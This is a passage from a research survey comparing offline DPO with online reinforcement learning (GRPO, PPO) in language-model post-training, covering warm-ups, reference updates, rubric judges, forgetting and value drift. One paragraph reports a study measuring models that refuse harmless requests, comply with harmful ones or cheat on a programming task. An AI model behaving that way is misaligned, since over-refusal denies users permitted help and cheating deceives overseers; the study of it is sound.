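If the responses only need to come from a slightly improved model, a developer could run a short online phase, collect responses once, and do the rest of the training offline. Verma and Ravindran tried this on maths with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model with GRPO for up to 1,000 steps, froze it, and had it write 8 solutions to each of 1,500 problems. For each problem with both right and wrong solutions, they paired one of each. They then trained the original model on these pairs, about 700 for Qwen, with ordinary DPO.

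The final model is trained from the original model and never went through the online phase, so any gain from the warm-up must have come through the pairs. Scores are percentages on MATH-500, and computing times are for Qwen on a single A100 GPU.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 45.8 | – |
| DPO, no warm-up | 56.2 | 47.1 | 2.2 |
| DPO after 150 GRPO steps | 62.4 | 46.4 | 3.8 |
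| DPO after 500 GRPO steps | 58.5 | 49.4 | 10.4 |
| DPO after 1,000 GRPO steps | 57.6 | 47.9 | 20.8 |
| GRPO only, groups of two | 51.6 | 46.1 | 26.6 |
| GRPO only, groups of four | 53.2 | 47.5 | 52.2 |

A short warm-up improved Qwen's score by 6.2 points and added less than two GPU-hours. Longer warm-ups helped less. This resembles Tang and colleagues' finding that offline training gains little from responses generated by policies that have finished online training.

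The comparison with GRPO is much less useful. To save computation, Verma and Ravindran limited responses during GRPO to 384 tokens, which cut off some solutions before they reached an answer, and sampled two or four responses per prompt, where 16 is typical. Plain offline DPO beat GRPO by almost five points on Qwen, the reverse of what Lanchantin and colleagues found, which suggests these settings badly hurt GRPO's performance. Verma and Ravindran acknowledge that better settings might close the gap.

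The paper attributes the benefit of a short warm-up to the quality of the pairs. A problem that the model solves about half the time should be more informative than one it nearly always or never solves, and a long warm-up leaves fewer such problems. The measurements support this only weakly. After 150 steps, Qwen solved 36.3% of the usable problems between three and five times out of eight, compared with 33.9% before the warm-up. With about 700 usable problems, the difference is roughly 11 problems, which is unlikely to explain a six-point gain. Across the six warm-up lengths, this share had a correlation of 0.37 with the final score, but six data points are too few for a correlation of that size to mean much.

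For Llama, some of the benefit may have come from formatting. At the start, the automatic checker couldn't read an answer in about 30% of Llama's responses, so some correct solutions counted as wrong. The warm-up taught the model to present its answers in a form the checker could read, which made the labels more accurate.

Two changes that required no online phase greatly increased the share of usable problems. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes responses more varied, raised the share from 23% to 47%. At the higher temperature, replacing the hardest problems with easier ones raised it from 26% to 47%.

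Generating new responses does not help if they are all alike. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves this with a prompt that has two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0.5. The reference policy generates the better one with probability $\exp(-c/\beta)$, where $c$ is a constant. If $c = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about once in 22,000 attempts. Nearly every pair then contains the worse response twice, so its label carries no information, and online DPO can stay at the reference policy for many rounds. Offline DPO on samples from the reference policy fails for the same reason.

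### Making old responses work like new ones

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) doubt that fresh responses are necessary. They explain the success of online training with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of ordinary ones. For example, if a gamble pays \$50 with probability 60% and \$100 with probability 20%, someone might weigh these outcomes as if their probabilities were 50% and 30%.

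Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to text. The "outcome" of a response is its log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and they argue that training should use responses in proportion to how likely people perceive them to be. Let $\omega$ be this perceived distribution over outcomes and $Q$ the distribution that training actually uses. If $v$ is the value that a person places on an outcome, they prove that the difference in expected value is at most

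$$\|v\|_\infty \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega \,\|\, Q)},$$

where $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value that $v$ can take. The current policy's own responses should roughly follow $\omega$, while responses from a much weaker or stronger model may be far from it. They also prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a limiting case of a sampling rule that imitates people's distorted sense of probability.

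The psychology is the weakest part of the argument. Liu and colleagues acknowledge assuming that people distort the probability of a model's responses in the same way as they do for money, but they didn't measure this. The bound also guarantees only that a small divergence means a small difference in value, and the difference can still be small when the divergence is large.

Their method stands up without the theory. It makes two changes to DPO, GRPO or KTO, a related method that learns from responses marked individually as good or bad:

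- Every $k$ steps, it replaces the reference policy with the policy from just before the latest update.
- It limits the ratio between each token's probability under the policy and under the reference to a range of about 0.22 to 4.48, before the loss uses it.

With $k = 1$, the reference is always one step behind the policy, so the implicit rewards stay close to zero. DPO then keeps updating the policy on pairs that would otherwise stop affecting it, and the policy can drift away from the original model. An earlier method, *BPO* (2024), also moves the reference, but in online training. It keeps the policy close to the model that generated the latest samples rather than to a fixed starting model.

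Liu and colleagues tested the two changes on Llama 3 8B Instruct with prompts from UltraFeedback. The offline responses came from other models, and the same reward model labelled both the offline and online responses. The online runs generated new responses about every 32 steps, so Lanchantin and colleagues would call them semi-online. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the online versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. With the two changes, offline training did as well as online training. Adding the changes to online training helped only slightly.

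Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, though clipping was needed to close the gap completely. In these experiments, the online runs updated the reference model every time they generated new responses, while the ordinary offline runs kept it fixed. Part of the online advantage may therefore come from updating the reference model, which developers can do without generating new responses.

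The method performed clearly worse when Liu and colleagues trained only on the quarter of the offline responses that were least likely under the starting model. Even in that quarter, the average log-probability per token ranged from −1.03 to −0.36, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 36% to 70%. In the other three quarters, the typical probability was about 70% or higher. So most of these responses were close to what the model might have written, even though other models wrote them. The result is good evidence that responses don't have to be new, but weaker evidence about data that look very different from the model's own writing.

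They also tested GRPO on maths with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Generating responses every 64 steps instead of every step made ordinary GRPO significantly worse. With the two changes, the model trained at this interval solved 59.3% of the MATH500 test problems, the same as with fully online GRPO. This run collapsed when they updated the reference at every step, so they had to update it every 12 to 24 steps instead. Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO runs worked without clipping even with 100 steps between generations, so DPO may be less sensitive to old responses than GRPO, although the two experiments used different models and data.

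For instruction following, online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as offline GRPO. The modified offline version took about twice as long as offline GRPO, so it was about six times as fast as online training.

### When each answer is expensive

Generating responses costs more when the model has to use outside services. A research agent, for example, may search the web a dozen times before it answers one question. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *OffSeeker* that training such an agent with GRPO for 50 steps cost about \$350 in search fees, and that each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

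One research team built its own agent without online training. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful research transcripts from proprietary models, then had it attempt further questions and used an AI judge to score the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts at each question with the two worst gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO. The model being trained generated all of these responses, but it did so before DPO began. The table compares the result with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size whose training included online reinforcement learning.

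| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT only | OffSeeker, SFT and DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score by one to four points, and OffSeeker was ahead on three benchmarks and behind on three. It already had most of its ability after fine-tuning on the stronger models' transcripts. The agents also had different training data, so the table can't show how much an online stage would have added to OffSeeker.

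Results for other agents suggest that online reinforcement learning could have added a lot to OffSeeker's performance or very little. Zhou and colleagues list scores for two agents before and after this kind of training. On BrowseComp-ZH, a benchmark of hard web searches in Chinese, WebSailor-v2, with 30 billion parameters, rose from 28.3 to 44.1, while DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7 to 15.1. OffSeeker gained only 2.4 points from DPO on the same benchmark, compared with WebSailor-v2's 15.8, but the larger model may have found more correct answers to learn from. All of these benchmarks test for correct answers, not for what people prefer.

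## What the later stages of published pipelines add

A training stage after DPO often uses new data as well as a new method, so any improvement may come from the data alone. Testing whether new judgements explain the improvement in published models requires knowing what signal each stage of their training used.

### Where the signal comes from

Llama 3 had no online reinforcement learning stage. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes six rounds of SFT followed by DPO. In each round, annotators compared answers from the latest models, and a reward model fitted to human comparisons picked the best of several sampled answers for SFT. DPO then trained the model mainly on the most recent comparisons, so the later rounds added new human judgements. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation and did better, especially at following instructions.

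For *Tülu 3*, the Allen Institute for AI built its DPO pairs from GPT-4o's ratings of answers by many models, including the institute's own. In the last stage, the institute trained the model using PPO, with automatic checks as the only reward.

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute, keeps this order but uses a wider mix of rewards in the last stage. For the reasoning model's DPO stage, the institute paired answers from a strong model with answers from a much weaker one and treated the strong model's as preferred. The reinforcement learning stage then used automatic checks for maths, code and precise instructions and, for open-ended requests, scores from an AI judge, which the DPO stage did not have.

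Three specialised systems from 2026 arrange the stages differently. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, compared DPO and GRPO as alternatives after SFT. Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, tried both methods on a small model for statistics and kept DPO. *TeleBoost* (2026) describes a video generator trained with GRPO first and DPO last.

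| Pipeline | Order of stages | Signal for DPO | Signal for online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | SFT and DPO, six times | New human comparisons in each round | None |
| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, PPO | GPT-4o's ratings | Automatic checks |
| Olmo 3 (reasoning model) | SFT, DPO, a variant of GRPO | A strong model's answers preferred to a weak model's | Automatic checks, plus an AI judge for open-ended requests |
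| Zhou and colleagues | SFT, then DPO or GRPO | Automatic check | Automatic check, with part credit for code that runs |
| Zeng and Huang | SFT, DPO, brief further SFT | Pairs written by Gemini, plus public maths pairs | GRPO tried and dropped |
| *TeleBoost* | SFT, GRPO, DPO | AI critics, deliberately spoiled videos, human experts | AI judges and automatic measures of motion and picture quality |

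The number of examples in a stage is a poor guide to how many preference judgements it adds. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on 2.15 million example answers for SFT, then 260,000 preference pairs for DPO, then 170,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. If automatic checks score all the answers to those prompts, the last stage adds no preference judgements, however many answers the model writes.

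Outsiders can't easily reconstruct this record for a closed model. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 methods for telling whether a model had trained on a particular text. They measured how often each method ranked a text from the training data above a similar text held out of training. Guessing would score 50%, and the best method averaged 52.9% across the three stages. These methods can't show which judgements went into which stage without the developer's own account of its data.

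### Before and after the last stage

*Tülu 3* reports scores after every stage, which lets readers separate the last stage's effect from DPO's. The table shows scores for the 8-billion-parameter version.

| Benchmark | What determines the score | After SFT | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Correct answers to school maths problems | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH | Correct answers to competition problems | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
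| IFEval | A program's check of explicit instructions | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | An AI judge's preference, corrected for length | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |

The last stage, PPO, helped most on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval. Its training data included problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and instructions with the kind of constraint that IFEval tests. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO added 21 points and PPO added one more, a gain that could be chance because the benchmark has only 805 prompts. In the 70-billion-parameter version, PPO raised the same score from 49.6 to 49.8.

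IFEval falls somewhere between correctness and preference. Someone who asks for an answer of fewer than 100 words does prefer one that short, but that preference is in the request, so a model can satisfy it without having learned what people generally like.

A verifiable reward gives patient and curt answers the same score if both are correct, so it doesn't directly train tone. It can still change style as a side effect. Suppose half of a model's answers work through the problem step by step and the other half are short, and that 80% of the step-by-step answers are correct but only 40% of the short ones are. If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the average reward is 0.6. If the advantage is the reward minus this average, step-by-step answers have an average advantage of +0.2 and short answers −0.2. Training then makes step-by-step answers more common, even though nobody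 has expressed a preference for them and the reward doesn't depend on whether users like them or find them tedious.

This makes a rise in win rate after such a stage hard to interpret. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a nine-point AlpacaEval gain after a maths stage, which could come from better reasoning or from a new style that the judge happened to score higher.

### An ablation with a correctness reward

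Zhou and colleagues ran one of the more controlled comparisons of the two methods. A language model had to formulate a business problem as a dynamic programme, a mathematical model for planning a series of decisions over time, and write code to solve it. A program then compared the code's numerical result with the known answer. In one example, a warehouse can hold three units at the end of each period, demand is random, and the goal is to choose how much to produce to minimise expected cost.

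Every run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and was tested on 90 easy and 42 hard textbook problems. The last column averages the easy and hard percentages, so each hard problem counts more than twice as much as an easy one.

| Training | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 4.8% | 7.9% |
| DPO only | 23.3% | 9.5% | 16.4% |
| GRPO only | 27.8% | 14.3% | 21.1% |
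| SFT only | 40.0% | 21.4% | 30.7% |
| SFT, then DPO | 48.9% | 21.4% | 35.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 66.7% | 40.5% | 53.6% |

The SFT model solved 45 of the 132 problems. Adding DPO raised this to 53, and adding GRPO instead raised it to 77. All eight problems that DPO gained were easy. The difference between DPO and GRPO is too large to be explained by chance, but the 42 hard problems are too few to measure the gap on them precisely.

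DPO and GRPO both learned from the same set of about 8,100 problems with known answers. For DPO, Zhou and colleagues sampled up to eight solutions at a time from the SFT model and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. Both methods therefore used the same standard of correctness, and neither used any preference judgements, so GRPO's advantage can't come from better information about what people want.

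However, GRPO had a richer signal. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.2 for code that ran but gave the wrong answer, and 0 for code that failed to run. Suppose the model gets a problem wrong in all eight attempts, but its code runs in four. DPO can't form a pair from these attempts, but GRPO can learn from them. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it favours the four attempts that ran as strongly as if they had been correct.

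GRPO also kept sampling from the model as it improved. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between reaching a useful partial answer and choosing a good next token once there. DPO trained on fixed solutions, so it could improve the model's choices only at partial answers that the SFT model already reached. Once a model trained with GRPO learns to set up a problem correctly, it can practise the steps that follow.

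The comparison doesn't show how well DPO could have done. Zhou and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, although a good setting for GRPO may be a poor one for DPO. Their DPO loss, as printed, also leaves out the reference policy. GRPO took about eight times as long on the same hardware, and no run used that extra time for further rounds of DPO. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths experiments, DPO with regularly refreshed answers did as well as GRPO, so it might have done so here too. Most pipelines apply GRPO after DPO, but none of these runs did.

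Zhou and colleagues later added data from a stronger teacher model, which raised the final average to 57.0%. Taking the most common of five answers to each problem raised it to 66.8% with no further training. The model could already reach correct answers to many problems that it failed on a single attempt, so part of the remaining difficulty was producing them consistently.

### When DPO is the better later stage

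Zeng and Huang reached the opposite conclusion about GRPO and DPO. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for statistics, tried each method as the next stage, and dropped GRPO because its results depended heavily on the settings. They applied both methods to only one of their SFT models, which scored as follows:

| Training | School maths (GSM8K) | Statistics questions | Science questions (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|
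| SFT only | 58.5 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO (range of three runs) | 54.0–57.2 | 40.1–40.4 | 35.3–39.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 57.9 | 40.1 | 40.3 |

Neither method improved this model much. The statistics test has 287 questions, so DPO's gain is one more correct answer and the best GRPO run's gain is two. DPO's main advantage was that it lowered scores on other tests less than GRPO did. Before this training, the original model scored 64.4 on GSM8K, higher than every version Zeng and Huang trained from it.

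The data also differed, probably in DPO's favour. The GRPO runs used statistics examples and GSM8K problems that were already in the SFT data. The DPO run used 2,382 statistics pairs and 2,393 maths pairs that the model hadn't seen, so the new judgements came from the DPO stage.

DPO helped more where SFT had done more harm. Another of their SFT models had fallen to 54.6 on GSM8K, and DPO raised it to 59.0 while slightly improving its statistics score. The new maths pairs may explain the recovery. In two other pipelines, which started from the base model instead of the instruction-tuned one, DPO lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 and 9.5 points. Zeng and Huang think the model with the smaller drop followed instructions too poorly to learn from the pairs. They suggest that the other model's knowledge was still too poorly integrated for DPO to be stable, even after extra instruction training. DPO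 was more stable than GRPO in their main experiment, but it didn't reliably preserve GSM8K scores across their pipelines.

The questions in all three benchmarks have correct answers, so this study can't show which method better captures what people prefer. The choice of DPO is more useful as evidence about training a 3-billion-parameter model on limited data.

*TeleBoost*'s reason for putting DPO last has more to do with preferences. A video can match its prompt and move smoothly, yet have poor pacing or inconsistent lighting. *TeleBoost* first uses GRPO for qualities that automatic scores can measure, including picture quality, motion and agreement with the prompt, and then uses DPO for qualities that are easier to judge by comparing two videos than by assigning a number.

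The automatic scores also become less useful as the generator improves. Once nearly every video gets a high score, the differences within a GRPO group are mostly noise. *TeleBoost* therefore shifts the reward during training from basic picture quality to motion, and then to finer details of the prompt. But this can't help with a quality that none of the scores measures, such as whether a scene has the right emotional tone.

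The DPO stage takes its pairs from three sources:

- Videos from the GRPO-trained model, which AI critics and automatic measures rank.
- Good videos paired with spoiled copies, in which the team has reversed, shuffled or frozen the frames.
- A smaller set of comparisons in which human experts consider lighting, story and emotional tone.

Only the last of these directly adds human judgements about the qualities that the reward misses. The team says it used the experts' comparisons to tune $\beta$, the strength of the constraint on DPO, so the comparisons may have had limited influence on the final model. The model learns something much simpler from the spoiled videos, namely that smoke shouldn't flow back into a chimney.

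In a human evaluation, people preferred the finished *TeleBoost* system to Wan2.2-14B, another video generator, 71% of the time overall, excluding ties. They preferred its picture quality 59% of the time, but about three quarters of the picture quality comparisons were ties. These results measure the combined effect of all the stages, so they don't show that DPO captured qualities that GRPO missed. The argument for running DPO after GRPO is plausible, and if it is right, online training need not be the stage that picks up the subtler preferences.

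### Rubrics and AI judges

An online stage can add information about preferences more directly if its reward comes from new judgements about open-ended answers. Developers increasingly use an AI judge for this, often with a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should do. The judge marks the answer on each item, and the reward combines the marks.

Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take. A rubric might give five points for stating the maximum daily dose, three for asking about other medicines, and one for avoiding jargon. An answer that states the dose in plain words but doesn't ask about other medicines gets six points out of nine, or a reward of 0.67. The rubric records why the answer got that score and can be used to score any number of new answers, while an ordinary preference pair would record only that this answer was better or worse than another.

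The new knowledge comes from whoever writes the rubric, sets the points and decides whether an answer meets each item. If doctors write the rubric, it can include medical priorities missing from the original comparisons. If an AI model writes it from the prompt alone, it contains that model's idea of a good answer, which may not match what users want. Scoring more answers with the same rubric adds no further information about people's preferences.

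In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan and colleagues had a language model turn each user's instructions into a checklist. A much larger AI judge then scored pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against the checklist, helped by small programs for items that code can check. Training on the results raised Qwen's scores by four points on FollowBench and six on InFoBench, which both test whether answers meet a list of requirements. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares whole answers, rose by three points.

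The researchers trained the model with DPO on pairs they had sampled and scored beforehand, although they call their method reinforcement learning. The checklists added new judgements, and the model benefited from them with only offline training. This is good evidence for the new-judgements reading, and it weakens the case that rubric rewards need online training. An online version might have gained more, since the judge could then have scored the improved model's answers too.

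Olmo 3 combines AI-judge scores with automatic checks in a single stage, so a gain on chat benchmarks after that stage could come from either. Repeating the stage without the judge would separate their effects. Running DPO on answers labelled by the same judge would show whether the gain required online training.

### What later training can erase

A later stage can also make a model worse at preferences it has already learned. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* by running DPO twice on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each time with pairs that reward a different quality. They updated only added weights, about 1% of the model's total.

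Ranking accuracy was measured by implicit reward on held-out pairs, with the original model as the reference, so the original model scores 50% by definition. The table tracks accuracy on the preference that each model learned first.

| Dataset | Learned first | Learned second | Accuracy on the first, before the second stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
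| Anthropic's comparisons | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

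In the worst case, training on harmlessness erased two thirds of the model's earlier helpfulness gains. The order of training mattered a great deal. On PKU-SafeRLHF, training on harmlessness second considerably reduced helpfulness, whereas the reverse order left harmlessness intact. This may be because the harmlessness pairs in that dataset give a much stronger signal.

On UltraFeedback, the preferences for honesty and instruction following both grew stronger in the second stage. They overlap so much that training on honesty alone had already raised accuracy on instruction following to 85.8%. A stage can therefore improve a preference that its labels don't target, and a developer who measured only the final model might attribute the improvement to the wrong data.

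Average margins can hide some of the damage. When the PKU-SafeRLHF model learned harmlessness second, its average margin on the helpfulness pairs rose from 0.62 to 1.23, but its accuracy fell by ten points. The average rose because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. With Anthropic's comparisons, helpfulness declined most on the pairs that the model had ranked most confidently.

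Bhandari and colleagues found little sign that the two preferences pull the model in opposite directions, which would be the obvious explanation for the loss of accuracy. The updates for the second preference were almost at right angles to those for the first, even where accuracy fell sharply. That isn't strong evidence against a conflict, because most directions are nearly at right angles in a space of 84 million adjustable weights. They think the model may instead drift once it stops seeing the earlier pairs. Using the first-stage model as the reference policy in the second stage didn't prevent this, since DPO's loss constrains the model only through the new pairs.

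Both stages in this experiment used DPO, and the researchers scored fixed responses rather than the models' own. An online stage might preserve more of the earlier preferences, because its KL penalty applies to the model's own answers. But that penalty protects them only on the prompts used in that stage. In *Tülu 3*, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on safety tests fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after PPO with automatic checks. The last drop is small, but a reward for correct answers does not reinforce the model's earlier caution.

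Zhao and colleagues treat preserving what a model has learned, which they call behavioural consolidation, as a separate task from teaching it something new. Sometimes a lighter final stage is enough to preserve earlier learning. After DPO, Zeng and Huang fine-tuned their best model on more statistics questions and answers. A full pass through the data lowered all three benchmark scores, including statistics. When they stopped after 150 steps and halved the number of adjustable weights, the maths and statistics scores stayed almost the same as after DPO, and only the science score fell, by about one point.

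## Whether later stages change a model's values and opinions

Most of the evidence so far concerns how good a model's answers are, but people often disagree about what a good answer would be. Asked about closing the borders, a model could argue for it, argue against it or decline to take a side, and we couldn't predict which from its scores on maths and chat benchmarks. If an online stage captures preferences that DPO misses, some of them might change which side the model takes.

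### Opinions before and after preference training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of four base models through post-training: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They first ran SFT on the models with either WildChat or Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions and answers mostly written by an older OpenAI model. They then trained them with PPO, DPO or SimPO, the DPO variant without a reference policy.

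To measure opinions, the researchers used 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The questions came from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times in its own words, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. If the average probability of support for immigration is 0.30 before a training stage and 0.45 after it, support has drifted by +0.15. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and found 92% agreement.

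SFT changed the models' opinions early in training. When the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and it was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. On Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, but the probability of a supportive one rose by 0.15. The content of the datasets explains the difference, although neither was designed to teach opinions. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, mostly because GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers, had declined to give an opinion. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples were supportive.

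Preference training on UltraFeedback then had these effects:

| Topic | Change in | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion | Opposition | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration | Opposition | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate change action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate change action | Opposition | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

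Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training rarely changes the values that SFT has set. Most of these numbers fit that conclusion, but the largest ones don't. PPO and SimPO both raised support for climate action by more than SFT on Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

The results don't show a clear difference between online and offline methods. PPO, which is online, raised support for immigration by 0.11, more than DPO's 0.02 but less than the 0.18 from SimPO, which is offline like DPO. All three methods made the model less neutral, but on immigration and climate DPO moved it mostly towards opposition, while the other two moved it towards support. The labels can't account for this difference, since all three methods started from the same preference pairs. It's unclear which method followed the labels most faithfully, because nobody measured which opinions UltraFeedback's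 AI judge would have preferred.

The preference pairs probably contained little information about opinions. Bhatia and colleagues compared the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback and in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and found that the two responses in most pairs took nearly the same position. The responses differed more in length, tone and style.

### Preference pairs with opposite opinions

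To test what each method does when the labels do favour an opinion, the researchers built a dataset of 9,453 prompts on the same 11 topics. For each prompt, a large Qwen model wrote one response that supported a given value and another that opposed it. One version of the dataset marked the supportive responses as chosen, and the other marked the opposing ones. The researchers trained PPO's reward model on the same labelled pairs they used for DPO and SimPO.

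The table shows how much each method increased the stance that the labels favoured, starting from the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | Stance the labels favoured | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Opposition | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate change action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate change action | Opposition | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
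| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Opposition | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Opposition | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

In this experiment, the model learned far more of the preference in the labels from DPO, the offline method, than from PPO, the online one. DPO could turn the model almost completely for or against abortion, while PPO left its answers as they were after SFT.

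The training settings may explain much of this. DPO's learning rate was 20 times as high as PPO's and SimPO's, so its updates could move the model much further. Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's smaller changes to its loss, which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses and has little effect once the model reaches it. They found that changing the margin made little difference, but that would also be expected if the low learning rate was limiting SimPO's changes.

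The paper attributes PPO's stability to the KL penalty, and PPO did change the model more when the penalty was weaker. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because PPO changed opinions much more after SFT on Alpaca. When the labels favoured opposition, PPO increased opposition to immigration by 0.37, compared with 0.26 for DPO, and it changed opinions more than DPO on eight of the 11 topics. The paper prints identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models in this experiment, presumably by mistake, so it isn't clear which model the figures describe.

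PPO's results on abortion could be due to a lack of opinionated samples to learn from, because the earlier training on WildChat makes models neutral. This can't explain the results on climate change. When DPO trained on labels favouring opposition, support for climate action fell by 0.40, so the starting model must have given support an average probability of at least 0.40. PPO therefore had plenty of supportive answers to reinforce, but it increased support by only 0.05.

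Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short 2026 post by Josh Engels and three colleagues, reports a similar pattern in safety behaviour. The researchers ran only the SFT stage on the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared the resulting models with the finished ones. Both were about equally likely to choose badly in ethical dilemmas, refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones or cheat on a programming task. This surprised the researchers, who caution that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. The comparison covers everything that happens after SFT, so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any offline preference training.

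### Training on a known mix of opinions

In each dataset that Bhatia and colleagues used, every label favoured the same side. Real judges disagree, and a method might handle a 60% majority differently from a unanimous vote. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the majority and the order of the training stages.

They used OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked thousands of Americans, with answers broken down by group. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. That left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

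Half of the questions went into training, each in 25 different wordings, and the other half tested whether the opinions carried over to new questions. The researchers made eleven versions of each training set, with the share of labels from one group rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. With 60% Democratic labels, the methods use the data as follows:

- SFT trains the model to imitate the Democratic answer in 60% of the examples and the Republican answer in the rest.
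- DPO always pairs the two answers, and the Democratic one is the chosen response 60% of the time.
- GRPO picks a target answer each time it uses a prompt, choosing the Democratic one with a probability of 0.6. It then samples eight responses and rewards those that select the target.

The base models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. All started with SFT, which taught them to answer with an option number. Some received only SFT, while others were then trained with DPO, GRPO or both, in either order. Only the last stage used the mixture under test. Any earlier stages used equal numbers of labels from both groups, so the last stage usually started from a model without a strong leaning.

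The agreement score shows which group a model sides with. If its answers match group 1's most common answer on $n_1$ questions and group 2's on $n_2$, then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

The amplification score shows whether the model exaggerates the majority in its training data. With $p$ for group 1's share of the labels,

$$\text{amplification} = \begin{cases} \text{agreement} - p & \text{if } p > 0.5, \\ p - \text{agreement} & \text{if } p < 0.5. \end{cases}$$

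After SFT and then DPO with 60% Democratic labels, Llama had an agreement score of 0.75 on the questions it had trained on. Its amplification, the score minus the share of Democratic labels, was 0.15. Replacing DPO with GRPO gave a score of 0.70. When GRPO came after DPO, reaching 0.74 required 80% Democratic labels.

### Which order exaggerates the majority most

The table shows amplification in points, averaged over every mixture except 0%, 50% and 100%. On this scale, a model that always sided with the majority would score +25, and a model that ignored the labels and stayed evenly split would score −25. The last two columns are averages across all three models and all three pairs of groups.

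| Stages | Llama on party, trained questions | All results, trained questions | All results, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +13.8 | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | +17.9 | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +11.4 | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +0.2 | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +17.3 | +12.9 | −8.8 |

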